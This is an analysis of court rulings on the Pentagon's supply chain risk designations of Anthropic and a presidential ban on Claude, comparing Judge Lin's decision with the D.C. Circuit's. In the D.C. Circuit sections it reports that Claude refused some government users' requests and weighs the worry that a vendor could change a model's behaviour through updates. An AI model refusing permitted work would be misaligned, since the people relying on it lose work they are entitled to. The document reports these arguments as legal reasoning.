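Anthropic's case was similar. Hegseth had officially labeled the company a security risk under a statute about adversaries, and Trump had said it was endangering American lives. Together, the three actions also took away its right to be considered for federal work. Losing the chance to compete was enough, so Anthropic did not have to show that it was entitled to any particular contract.

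The government cited news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing as evidence that the company had suffered no stigma. But Lin had blocked the ban in March, so the reports could not show how the ban would have affected Anthropic if it had stayed in force. The government also argued that not every agency had obeyed before the injunction. Lin replied that the right question was what the posts had ordered.

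After finding a protected interest, Lin had to decide what procedure Anthropic should have received. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh the importance of the interest, the risk that the existing procedure will lead to a mistake, and the burden on the government of doing more. The risk of a mistake was decisive. The main danger described in Michael's memorandum was that Anthropic would interfere with a deployed model. Anthropic could not do this, and could easily have explained why if anyone had asked.

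Hegseth's warning of 24 February did not include the facts on which the Pentagon would base the designation, so Anthropic could not answer them.

The government's best answer was that Anthropic could object afterward, either by seeking reconsideration within the 30 days allowed by the designation letter or by going to court. A later hearing can be enough in an emergency, such as when the government freezes the assets of a suspected terrorist group that might otherwise move its money. Lin found no comparable urgency, because the Pentagon controlled when it would deploy any future Claude model and so had time to hear from Anthropic first. She also rejected the argument that section 3252 permits secrecy, since the government had filed its entire administrative record publicly.

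Lin did not require advance notice for every designation. Section 3252 often applies to foreign actors without due process rights, or to real emergencies, but Anthropic was an American company with a large federal business. She held the same 14 agencies liable as on the First Amendment claim, and this ruling supports the same declaration and injunction. An appeals court could therefore reject her view of the government's motives and still find that the government should have heard Anthropic before imposing the ban.

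### The contractor boycott and the section 3252 designation

Anthropic's main APA claim concerned only Hegseth and the Pentagon. The contractor boycott was the easier part because the government agreed that no statute authorized it. The government's only real defense was that Lin could not review the boycott.

Under the APA, courts generally review only final agency action, meaning a decision that completes the agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. The government argued that Hegseth's post did not qualify because he had no power to impose a boycott. Lin thought accepting this argument would defeat the statute's purpose, since an agency could then escape review by going far enough beyond its powers. Hegseth wrote in the post that it was effective immediately and the decision was final. The Pentagon also has wide discretion over which contractors it uses, so it could have enforced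 the boycott by quietly declining to work with companies that ignored it. Several law firms had already suggested that defense contractors might need to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

The designation raised harder questions. The first was whether Anthropic was, as the statute requires, an adversary that might sabotage a national security system. Michael had argued that it was, because its usage restrictions gave it an "operational veto." Lin held that Congress had been concerned with covert acts such as hidden malicious code. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and asked the Pentagon to agree to them. According to Parloff, Mongan argued at the hearing that a real saboteur would have promised the Pentagon whatever it wanted and then sabotaged the system.

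In court, the government relied less on the restrictions themselves and argued that Anthropic's hostile statements and its executive's question about the military operation suggested the company might resort to sabotage if it did not get its way. It also asked for the greatest possible deference, because predicting security risks is the Pentagon's job. Lin replied that even "maximum deference" requires some reason to expect sabotage, and that the government had none. Many technology vendors could hide something in an update. If being difficult or asking questions made a vendor an adversary, the limits Congress put in the statute would mean nothing.

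Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government in the parallel case, criticized the ruling the next day. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that the decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential AI vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses." The D.C. Circuit took a similar view of the section 4713 designation in September, finding that the Secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

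Lin answered in part that the Pentagon could use its ordinary purchasing powers to stop using Claude. The government said these powers would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor. She noted that Michael had not mentioned this concern in his memorandum, and that procurement rules already bar many subcontracts above $45,000 with companies the government has excluded. Those rules exempt commercially available off-the-shelf products, which might include some versions of Claude, so they may not fully solve the problem. But nobody at the Pentagon had explained why they were inadequate.

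That omission was also a procedural violation. Before making a designation, the Secretary must determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available," and must tell congressional committees which measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth signed a statement that repeated the statutory language. He then sent the committees six identical notices that did not discuss any alternatives.

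In addition, the wrong official had assessed the risk. The Pentagon's regulations assign this task to the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence, but Michael had done it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He explained that his office had taken over AI-related assessments after reorganizations in 2025, but he did not say that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable or that anyone had amended the regulations.

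The government argued that these errors were harmless because Hegseth had already made up his mind. A court can excuse a procedural error only if it clearly made no difference, and Lin would not assume that Hegseth would have ignored better information or that Congress would have done nothing if properly notified.

Finally, Lin found the designation arbitrary and capricious, partly because the stated reasons looked like a pretext. The Supreme Court held in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the census citizenship question case, that an agency must give its real reasons for a decision. Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday, Michael wrote the justification on Monday, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday. The only supporting document from before the order was a vendor's preliminary report of 26 February, which contained no evidence of the risks Michael described. The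 later change from shutdowns to poisoned updates also suggested that officials had looked for reasons after making the decision.

The government replied that a Secretary may begin with a preference, citing *Biden v. Texas* (2022). In that case, however, the agency had spent six weeks reconsidering a question it had already studied.

Besides the Pentagon's own record, Lin considered Ramasamy's declaration as technical background and Michael's 4 March email as evidence of pretext. She wrote that she would have reached the same result without either, which makes her decision less vulnerable if an appeals court excludes them. This claim supports vacating the designation and the contractor boycott. The finding that Anthropic did not fit the definition matters most for the future, because the Pentagon could correct a missing notice or assessment, but this finding prevents it from designating Anthropic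 again for the same reasons.

### The agencies' own orders

The second APA claim concerned what individual agencies did after the two posts. Under 5 U.S.C. 558(b), an agency may not impose a sanction or issue an order "except within jurisdiction delegated to the agency and as authorized by law." Lin had already found that the ban violated the First Amendment and due process, so an order carrying it out was not authorized by law.

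The nine agencies whose orders Lin vacated lost on this claim. Eight had acted on Trump's post, most within hours, and the Pentagon had acted on Hegseth's post and the designation.

The government described all this as "internal IT housekeeping." According to Parloff, Harlow told Lin that several agencies had no contract with Anthropic and reached Claude through a cloud provider that offered many AI models. He said courts should not supervise such routine choices. That argument would be strong if an agency had compared the models and preferred another, but agency after agency had said it was following the President, and the orders prevented Anthropic from seeking further business with them.

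Anthropic lost against the other five agencies that had begun to cut off Claude, because it had not shown that their actions were final. The Department of Health and Human Services, for example, had announced that it "will be disabling" Claude, but was also telling employees to work out which of their systems depended on it and to look for alternatives.

The distinction is clearer for some of the five agencies than for others. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission were told to remove Claude from the website and make sure nobody could use it, which sounds nearly as definite as the Office of Personnel Management blocking access. Lin cited about a page of the record for each agency and did not explain the differences in detail.

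These five agencies are still liable on the constitutional claims because those claims did not depend on finality. Lin found that all five violated due process by beginning to comply with the ban before Anthropic received notice or a chance to object, and that they retaliated against Anthropic by taking part in carrying out the ban.

The section 558(b) ruling supports vacating the nine agencies' orders. It depends more on the constitutional claims than the ruling on the designation does, since Lin found the orders unlawful only because they violated the Constitution. If an appeals court rejected both constitutional claims, the section 558(b) claim would probably fail too.

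### Why the claim about the President's powers failed

Anthropic also argued that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. A president's power to issue an order must come from a statute or the Constitution, as the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills.

Anthropic had named four procurement statutes, but only as examples of how Congress regulates exclusion from federal contracts, and it did not claim that Trump had violated any of them. Under *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), an argument that a president exceeded his statutory authority is not automatically a constitutional claim. Anthropic therefore had to show that Trump had clearly exceeded whatever background authority the Constitution gives him, and Lin found that its "passing references" to the statutes and to Congress's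 spending power were not enough.

The ruling on this claim was more about how Anthropic had argued it than about the limits of presidential power, so another company might succeed with a fuller argument. The loss mattered little to Anthropic in this case because, although the claim supports none of the relief, the two constitutional claims were enough for an injunction against carrying out Trump's post.

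### Results by claim and defendant

The table shows which side won each claim. A dash means that the claim did not concern those agencies.

| Defendants | First Amendment retaliation | Due process | APA: designation and boycott | APA: section 558(b) | President exceeded his powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Department of War and Hegseth | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Government |
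| Treasury, State, Energy, Homeland Security, General Services Administration, Office of Personnel Management, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Federal Housing Finance Agency | Anthropic | Anthropic | — | Anthropic | Government |
| Health and Human Services, Commerce, Veterans Affairs, Securities and Exchange Commission, NASA | Anthropic | Anthropic | — | Government | Government |
| Social Security Administration, Federal Reserve Board, National Endowment for the Arts, Executive Office of the President | Government | Government | — | Government | Government |

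## Why did the court set the designation aside and add an injunction?

Lin set the section 3252 designation aside because she found it unlawful in substance and the government had not shown that removing it would do any harm. She added an injunction because vacatur cancels only agency actions, so it could not cancel the Presidential Directive. The government had opposed all of this relief, arguing that Lin could not issue a declaration against the President, that the designation should stay in force while the Pentagon corrected any mistakes, and that Anthropic did not need an injunction. She answered these arguments in about three pages near the end of the August opinion, and some of her answers have stronger legal support than others.

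### Declaring the President's order unlawful

Federal courts are very reluctant to give orders to a president, but Trump was not a defendant, and Lin directed her relief at agencies. She cited *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, in which the steel companies sued Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer rather than President Truman. The Supreme Court upheld an injunction against Sawyer, and to do so it had to decide whether Truman's order was lawful. Courts have reviewed presidential orders this way ever since, so the practice is settled law. Anthropic lost its own *Youngstown* claim, about the limits of presidential power, but that does not matter here because a court can also stop an agency from carrying out an order that violates the First Amendment.

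*Youngstown* involved an injunction, and Lin did not cite a case about declarations. The gap is small, since a court that can stop a cabinet secretary from following an order can presumably also declare the order unlawful. According to Parloff, Anthropic's lawyer, Mongan, complained at the July hearing that the government's position seemed to leave a company no way to get any review of a presidential directive that rested on no statute and violated the Constitution.

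### Leaving an unlawful decision in force

The government next argued that if Lin found the Pentagon's measures violated the APA, she should send them back to the Pentagon without cancelling them. Under this remedy, called remand without vacatur, an agency's decision stays in force while the agency gets a chance to correct its mistake. Anthropic could therefore have won its APA claim and still been designated a supply chain risk.

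The APA requires courts to set aside unlawful agency action and does not mention leaving such action in place, but judges have long done so when cancelling it would do more harm. In the Ninth Circuit, the choice depends on how serious the agency's errors were and how disruptive it would be to cancel a decision that the agency might soon make again.

Lin took this test from a case about a power plant. Willamette Law Online's *California Communities Against Toxics v. EPA* (2012) explains that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved a plan letting California transfer air quality credits to a new plant called Sentinel, then admitted that its reasoning was flawed. The Ninth Circuit left the approval in force. According to the copy of the opinion on InforMEA, an environmental law portal, the judges reasoned that the region might run short of electricity the next summer without Sentinel,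 and that blackouts would force people to use polluting diesel generators. Stopping construction would also have hurt a billion-dollar project that employed 350 workers.

According to Parloff, Harlow, for the government, told Lin that Anthropic's case was a prime candidate for the same treatment. Harlow said the Pentagon would probably fix any procedural oversights and reach the same decision again. Mongan did not object to giving the Pentagon another chance as long as Lin vacated the designation first, although he saw no lawful way for it to designate Anthropic again. Both sides agreed that the contractor boycott needed no remand if Lin cancelled it.

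Lin found that both parts of the test favored Anthropic. She considered the errors serious, and the government had not shown that vacatur would endanger national security or cause any other harm. Judges usually have to predict the effects of canceling a decision, but Lin had already suspended the designation and the boycott for about five months, and the government could not name any harm that had resulted.

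The lack of harm during those months is limited evidence, because the Pentagon was moving away from Claude, as the March order allowed, and still had the section 4713 designation. It suggests that the Pentagon could manage without the section 3252 designation, but it does not prove that relying on Anthropic would have been safe. Lin did not need to decide whether it would have been, because vacating the designation did not require the Pentagon to rely on Anthropic.

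### Hesai and the Iranian opposition cases

The government's best precedents came from the D.C. Circuit, which had repeatedly left designations in force even after finding that officials had denied the organizations a fair hearing.

The D.C. Circuit (2001) first did this in a case brought by the National Council of Resistance of Iran and the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, two opposition groups that the State Department had designated as a single foreign terrorist organization. The judges held that the Secretary of State should have told the groups in advance, shown them the unclassified evidence and let them respond. They admitted that a "strict and immediate application" of the law could require them to revoke the designations. But they left the designations in place because of the Secretary's foreign policy and national security concerns, and because the designations were due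 to expire in about four months.

The People's Mojahedin later asked the State Department to lift its designation, and the Secretary refused, again without first showing the group the unclassified material she relied on. Some of it, including an allegation that members had planned suicide attacks in the Iraqi city of Karbala, came out only during the lawsuit. The D.C. Circuit (2010) found another due process violation and again left the designation in place.

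The D.C. Circuit followed the two Iranian cases in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). Hesai, which makes laser sensors for vehicles, won its due process claim but stayed on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon had listed it again in June 2026, so cancelling the 2024 listing would have made little practical difference. The judges conceded that the new listing also arguably weakened the security case for keeping the old one.

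Lin relied on *Hesai* when she found that Anthropic should have had a hearing, but she did not follow it on the remedy because the D.C. Circuit had found only procedural errors in these cases. An agency that failed to hold a hearing can hold one and may properly reach the same result. A hearing could not correct the Pentagon's mistake about Anthropic, because Lin had held that the company did not fit the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Reconsidering the boycott also would not have given Hegseth the power to impose it.

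She describes the cases accurately, but they support her less than her description suggests. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit expressly declined to decide whether the evidence justified the designation, and in *Hesai* it did not reach the company's APA claims, so it found only procedural errors in those two cases. The decisions do not show how it would have handled a substantive error.

On 5 August, the Ninth Circuit decided a different kind of case, *Committee for a Better Arvin v. U.S. EPA* (2026), and left an EPA rule in force despite a substantive error. The judges held, over a dissent, that the EPA had exceeded its authority by excusing California from some pollution cuts that state officials considered infeasible. They kept the rule because setting it aside could have left the San Joaquin Valley without backup measures against air pollution while the agency reconsidered. Lin did not mention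 the decision when she explained her choice of remedy.

*Arvin* differs from Anthropic's case mainly in the harm that vacatur would have caused. In *Arvin* and *California Communities*, vacating the agency's decision might have made the air dirtier, which was the problem Congress passed the statute to address. The government identified no similar harm from vacating Anthropic's designation. The lack of disruption is therefore a stronger basis for vacatur than the distinction between procedure and substance, although Lin gave more weight to the distinction.

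Another recent case has facts closer to Anthropic's. On 7 August, Chief Judge James Boasberg of the federal district court in Washington issued a preliminary injunction barring the Pentagon from enforcing its designation of WuXi AppTec as a Chinese military company, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The Pentagon had acted under the same statute as in *Hesai*, but Boasberg concluded that all three of its reasons were factually deficient. Because the injunction was preliminary, he did not yet have to choose between vacatur and remand.

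Lin's decision to vacate the designation depends heavily on her view that Anthropic did not fit the statute. If the Ninth Circuit read section 3252 as the D.C. Circuit read section 4713 in September, the remaining errors might be mostly procedural, and the remedy from *Hesai* would be easier to justify. The boycott would be unaffected because no statute authorized it.

### Whether Anthropic needed an injunction at all

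A plaintiff who wins a lawsuit does not automatically get a permanent injunction. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test federal courts now apply widely, the plaintiff must show four things:

- It has suffered an irreparable injury.
- Other remedies, such as money, would not make up for the injury.
- The balance of hardship between the two sides favors an injunction.
- An injunction would not harm the public interest.

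The government argued that Anthropic had not met this test. On the first factor, Lin relied mainly on the Ninth Circuit's rule that losing a constitutional right is itself an irreparable injury, since she had already found two constitutional violations. She added that the ban would continue to discourage speech if it were reinstated, and that nobody had rebutted Anthropic's estimate that it would lose billions of dollars in revenue.

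The government replied, as it had on the due process claim, that Anthropic was thriving. It said the company "continues to speak freely," its valuation had risen, and agencies had not yet terminated its contracts. Lin again attributed this to the March injunction, and added that nothing in the record suggested the company would stay safe without it.

The weeks before the injunction are better evidence of what the ban would have done. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and many defense contractors looked into ending their reliance on Claude. Things were calmer after the injunction. According to Parloff, Mongan told Lin in July that most agencies were still working with Anthropic and that two had paused their contracts. He did not know of any agency that had cancelled a contract since March.

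Lin's answer is incomplete, however. The March injunction did not cover the section 4713 designation, so the Pentagon still officially considered Anthropic a risk while the company's valuation rose. This suggests that the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott threatened Anthropic's business more than a Pentagon designation alone did.

Lin also considered whether the government's compliance since March had made an injunction unnecessary. She applied the rule from *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) that it must be "absolutely clear" that a defendant who has stopped its unlawful conduct will not start again. Courts normally use this rule to decide whether a case has become moot, and it favors plaintiffs more than the usual test for an injunction. Anthropic would probably have met either test, because the government was still defending the ban and had refused to agree to an order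 against it, and Hegseth had never withdrawn his post.

For the same reasons, Lin found that money would not be an adequate remedy. She considered the remaining two factors together, accepting that national security is a weighty interest but finding no evidence that the ban would avert any specific risk. The injunction also placed little burden on the government, because agencies could still end their contracts with Anthropic lawfully. Harlow had asked for that protection at the hearing in case he lost, and for relief tailored to each defendant. He also objected to the compliance report in Anthropic's proposed order, arguing that nobody questioned the government's compliance with the March injunction.

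Lin applied settled law in a conventional way. An appeals court could weigh the factors differently, but the government gave her very little to weigh in its favor.

### Whether vacatur would have been enough

The government also argued that Lin could not use both vacatur and an injunction to remedy the same harm. The idea comes from *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), in which a judge had cancelled the Agriculture Department's approval of a genetically engineered variety of alfalfa and had also banned almost all new planting of it. The Supreme Court struck down the planting ban, reasoning that the plaintiffs did not need an injunction if the "less drastic remedy" of vacatur was enough to redress their injury.

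Lin called this statement dicta, a remark that was not necessary to the Supreme Court's decision and so does not bind other courts. That is debatable, because the Court gave it as one of two reasons for striking down the planting ban. But Lin's decision did not depend on that label. *Monsanto* involved only a statute, while Anthropic had also won on constitutional claims. Lin did not decide whether the rule applies to a case with both kinds of claims, but assumed that it did and found that Anthropic needed an injunction anyway. To defeat the injunction under *Monsanto*, the government would therefore have to persuade an appeals court both that the rule applies and that vacatur alone gives Anthropic enough protection.

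Vacatur alone would probably not have been enough to address the Presidential Directive. The APA lets courts set aside the actions of agencies, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency. Without an injunction, Anthropic would therefore have had to challenge each new order that an agency based on Trump's post.

The two remedies overlap more at the Pentagon. Once Lin had vacated the designation and the boycott, an order not to enforce them added little except the threat of contempt. But according to the Clearinghouse, she vacated only the part of Hegseth's post that imposed the boycott. She thought it was "a close call" whether his instruction to designate Anthropic was a final agency action separate from the formal designation, and she left the question open. That instruction was never withdrawn, and the injunction prevents officials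 from acting on it again.

Lin's other reason was that vacatur would not guard against further retaliation. This is true, but the injunction may not fully protect Anthropic either. According to the Clearinghouse, the injunction forbids the government to implement, enforce or give effect to the directives. If the Pentagon punished Anthropic in 2027 for a new essay by Amodei, without relying on the earlier posts, the company might have to file another lawsuit.

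### Why Lin refused a seven-day stay

Lin had allowed a seven-day delay in March, but in August she refused one because the government had not shown that the injunction would cause it irreparable harm. She wrote that the government had followed similar restrictions for months and had "ample opportunity" to identify any such harm.

A delay would also have had a different effect in August, although Lin did not discuss this. In March, the delay kept a month-old ban in force for another week. By August, the ban had not been in force since early April, and the March order was due to end with the final judgment. Unless Lin extended that order, a week's stay would have left no injunction to stop agencies from following Trump's post during that week. After she refused, the government could still ask the Ninth Circuit for a stay.

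## Why is Anthropic still excluded from Pentagon systems?

Anthropic is still excluded from Pentagon systems because Lin's August ruling vacated only one of the department's two supply chain risk designations. The other, made under section 4713, covers more of the Pentagon's technology than the vacated one and has been in force since Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March 2026. The D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

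### How section 4713 differs from section 3252

Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets agencies exclude information technology that threatens national security. According to the law firm Jones Walker, it applies across federal procurement, while section 3252 is a narrower military statute that Congress enacted in 2011. Any agency head can use section 4713, but only for that agency's own purchases. Hegseth's determination therefore excludes Anthropic from the Pentagon but not from the Treasury.

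The two definitions of "supply chain risk" differ by only a few words. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it. Section 4713 uses "any person" instead of "adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert." Much of the D.C. Circuit case depended on these differences.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
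| **Source of the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Final, catch-all verb** | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| **Technology covered** | National security systems | Information technology more generally |
| **Who can use it** | The Pentagon | Any agency head, for that agency |
| **Advance notice to the supplier** | Not required by the statute | Required, except in urgent cases |
| **Where a company can sue** | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
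| **Anthropic's designation** | Vacated on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026 |

Under section 4713, agency heads can bar contracts with a supplier and bar contractors from using that supplier as a subcontractor on the agency's work. They must first find in writing that this is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. They must also notify the supplier and let it respond before they decide. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, they can act first and let the supplier respond as soon as practicable afterward. Hegseth relied on that exception.

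Congress also specified which court can review an action taken under section 4713. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company has 60 days from the notice to file a petition in the D.C. Circuit. Another provision, 41 U.S.C. 1327, bars every other court from reviewing the action. Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington.

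This also limits what Lin's injunction can do. She barred the Pentagon from carrying out the Hegseth Directive, and the section 4713 designation arguably carried out the same instruction. But she could not have applied the injunction to the designation without deciding a question that Congress reserved for the D.C. Circuit. On 3 September, a week after her final judgment, Emil Michael correctly said that Anthropic remained designated, as he had after her March ruling.

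### The refusal to suspend the designation

On 11 March, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation during the case. It estimated it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. It also pointed out that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by wanting Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

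On 8 April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to stay the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints the order, in which they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained vital AI technology "during an active military conflict."

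Although the judges refused Anthropic's request, they wrote that the company had raised "substantial challenges" and would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to the trade publication SupplyChainBrain. They put the case on a fast schedule for that reason. Lin's injunction had taken effect six days before the refusal, so agencies were restoring access to Claude while the Pentagon could still lawfully exclude it.

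### The argument and the months after it

Fifteen amicus briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including briefs from retired military officers, 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Catholic moral theologians. One, from Joel Thayer, supported the government. The briefs for Anthropic seem to have had little effect on two of the three judges.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the argument on 19 May, Judges Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth's decision. They worried mainly that Claude was unpredictable. Katsas said it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work," and Rao called it "a fundamental black box." Judge Henderson harshly criticized the decision.

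Two days after the argument, the judges ordered more briefs on their own initiative. On 3 June, while the case was still undecided, Hegseth refused Anthropic's request to reconsider the designation, a refusal that later helped the government win. The judges combined the case with a second Anthropic petition on 24 June and asked for another round of briefs, over Henderson's objection. Despite the fast schedule, the case took six months.

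### The majority's reasoning

Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. The case for the Pentagon is that commanders need software that works when they use it. If Claude refuses a task during an operation, the people relying on it are in the same danger whether Anthropic trained it to refuse out of malice or conscience.

Katsas found that the statute covers this danger. The statute does not mention enemies, and "any person" includes an American company. He read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic. Under those definitions, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates its design to deny a function.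 Katsas wrote that the statute's definition depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." The text gives him some support, since Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list.

In the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas relied partly on facts that came from Anthropic. He wrote that the company admits it builds restrictions into Claude. For example, it has trained Claude not to help make biological or nuclear weapons, and it trains Claude on a written "constitution" of principles and values. Amodei has described the result as an "identity, character, values, and personality." Katsas added that the restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked.

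Anthropic answered that it has no back door or remote "kill switch" for a model it has already delivered. That did not persuade the majority, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior again each time it trains a new version. The Pentagon could avoid new versions only by keeping an old one indefinitely, and Katsas wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." This is a good answer to the kill switch argument because the risk it describes comes from ordinary product development, which nobody disputes Anthropic controls.

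Katsas also thought the Anthropic executive's question about a military operation gave the Pentagon a concrete reason to worry. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. But the company had itself put press reports about the episode into the record, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed account of the opinion by the news site Bot Mutiny. According to those reports, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

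The majority gave the Pentagon "more deference" because the case involved assessments of national security. That deference mattered most for the requirement to consider less intrusive measures, such as excluding Claude from some uses and keeping it for others. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of examining every possible use of Claude by every main contractor. This is a plausible reason for a total exclusion, but nearly any agency could give it, so the requirement will seldom prevent such exclusions if that reason is enough.

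#### Notice and due process

Anthropic argued that Hegseth had no real emergency and so should have heard from the company before excluding it. Katsas held that any such error made no difference, because Anthropic could not show that an earlier chance to respond would have helped. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had considered the response and refused to change his mind on 3 June.

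One weakness in the majority's approach is that by June, Hegseth had already defended the designation in public and in two courts, and an official in that position is less likely to change his mind than one who has not yet decided. The approach also gives agencies some reason to act first, since a later refusal to reconsider can cure the mistake.

The constitutional claim failed for a similar reason. The majority held that the Pentagon had needed to move quickly and could give Anthropic notice and an opportunity to respond after the exclusion. The six-month phase-out casts some doubt on that conclusion, because the Pentagon kept using the product it had urgently excluded. But the government's position has some logic, since a buyer may need to immediately stop increasing its reliance on a supplier even if removing what it already uses takes months.

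#### Retaliation

Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's public advocacy about AI safety, but he found no causal link between that advocacy and the exclusion. In his view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term that the department considered essential.

The sequence of events supports him, since Hegseth's ultimatum was about contract terms and the exclusion followed Anthropic's refusal. Michael's complaint about the company's hostility in the press fits that explanation least well.

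### Henderson's dissent

Henderson disagreed about what the statute means. She applied the usual rule that a general word at the end of a list takes its meaning from the words around it. Because "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," she read it to cover only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. She also drew on the history of the 2018 act, which in her view Congress passed to deal with "nefarious actors."

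Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, so they do not fit that description. Henderson concluded that Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes.

Her argument about the consequences is harder to answer than the one about the list. She wrote that under the majority's definitions, a contractor that can and will enforce a restriction on its product poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating it. Software companies routinely limit what customers may do with their products, and any limit a vendor builds into its software withholds a function from someone. The company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk a designation.

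The majority would presumably reply that the definition is only the first step, and that an agency head must still find the exclusion necessary and the alternatives inadequate. But the majority deferred to Hegseth on those findings. In practice, the main protection for other vendors may be that the Pentagon needs their products.

Under Henderson's reading, the Pentagon could still have avoided a supplier it distrusted by choosing another through ordinary procurement. But it would have lost a quick way to also keep Claude out of its contractors' work for the department.

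According to CCIA, her dissent dealt only with the statute. Her reading of it would have decided the case for Anthropic, so she did not need to reach the constitutional claims. Anthropic therefore has no dissenting opinion to support its retaliation and due process arguments.

### Do the two courts contradict each other?

The two courts' rulings do not contradict each other because they apply different statutes. Lin held under section 3252 that Anthropic was not an "adversary" that might commit covert sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit held under the 2018 act that it was a "person" that might manipulate its own product. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252's narrower definition, but held that her decision did not control the D.C. Circuit's review.

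The courts disagreed about the evidence. Hegseth signed both designations on 3 March, and both were based largely on the same four-page memorandum from Michael. Lin opened her August opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California by calling the government's record "slim," while the majority in Washington found "ample support."

Part of this comes from the different legal questions. Lin was looking for evidence that Anthropic might sabotage the military, and found none. Katsas needed only evidence that Anthropic controls how Claude behaves, which Anthropic accepts. But the two judges also gave different weight to the same kinds of facts:

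- **New versions of Claude.** Lin relied on the Pentagon's own testing. The majority thought that the need for new versions gave Anthropic continuing influence over a system the military depended on.
- **Refused requests.** Lin discounted the refusals at the CDC, which involved the ordinary commercial model. Katsas counted refusals to government users as evidence of the risk.
- **The overseas operation.** Lin saw one executive's question and no attempt to interfere. Katsas saw a dispute that left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

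Lin's treatment of the refusals seems better than the majority's, since the Pentagon was not buying the model that had refused. The majority has the stronger point about new versions, because testing can reduce the risk of an unwelcome change in a model but cannot rule it out.

The majority also reasoned from the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude to the two that the company wanted in the contract, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance of Americans. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two limits. The majority's conclusion therefore depends on what Anthropic might train a future model to refuse. That fear may be reasonable, but the company's existing restrictions on biological weapons are only indirect evidence for it.

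#### The constitutional rulings

The rulings on retaliation are the hardest to reconcile, because Lin attributed the government's actions to Anthropic's speech, while the majority attributed the exclusion to the company's refusal to sign.

The courts may have ruled differently because they were judging different conduct. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott that reached private business, and such excessive measures suggest punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is closer to what a dissatisfied customer might do. But this is only a partial explanation, because Lin also held that the section 3252 designation was retaliation, and that designation was narrower than the one the D.C. Circuit upheld. It would be strange if Hegseth had signed both on the same day, the narrower one to punish Anthropic and the broader one for an unrelated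 reason.

The majority's explanation is also hard to reconcile with the government lawyers' statement to Lin that the Pentagon would have feared hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract's terms.

The due process rulings conflict more narrowly, over whether there was an emergency. Lin saw no emergency, but the majority did, and the statute before it expressly allows notice after the fact in urgent cases. By September, the majority could also point to a completed exchange between Anthropic and Hegseth.

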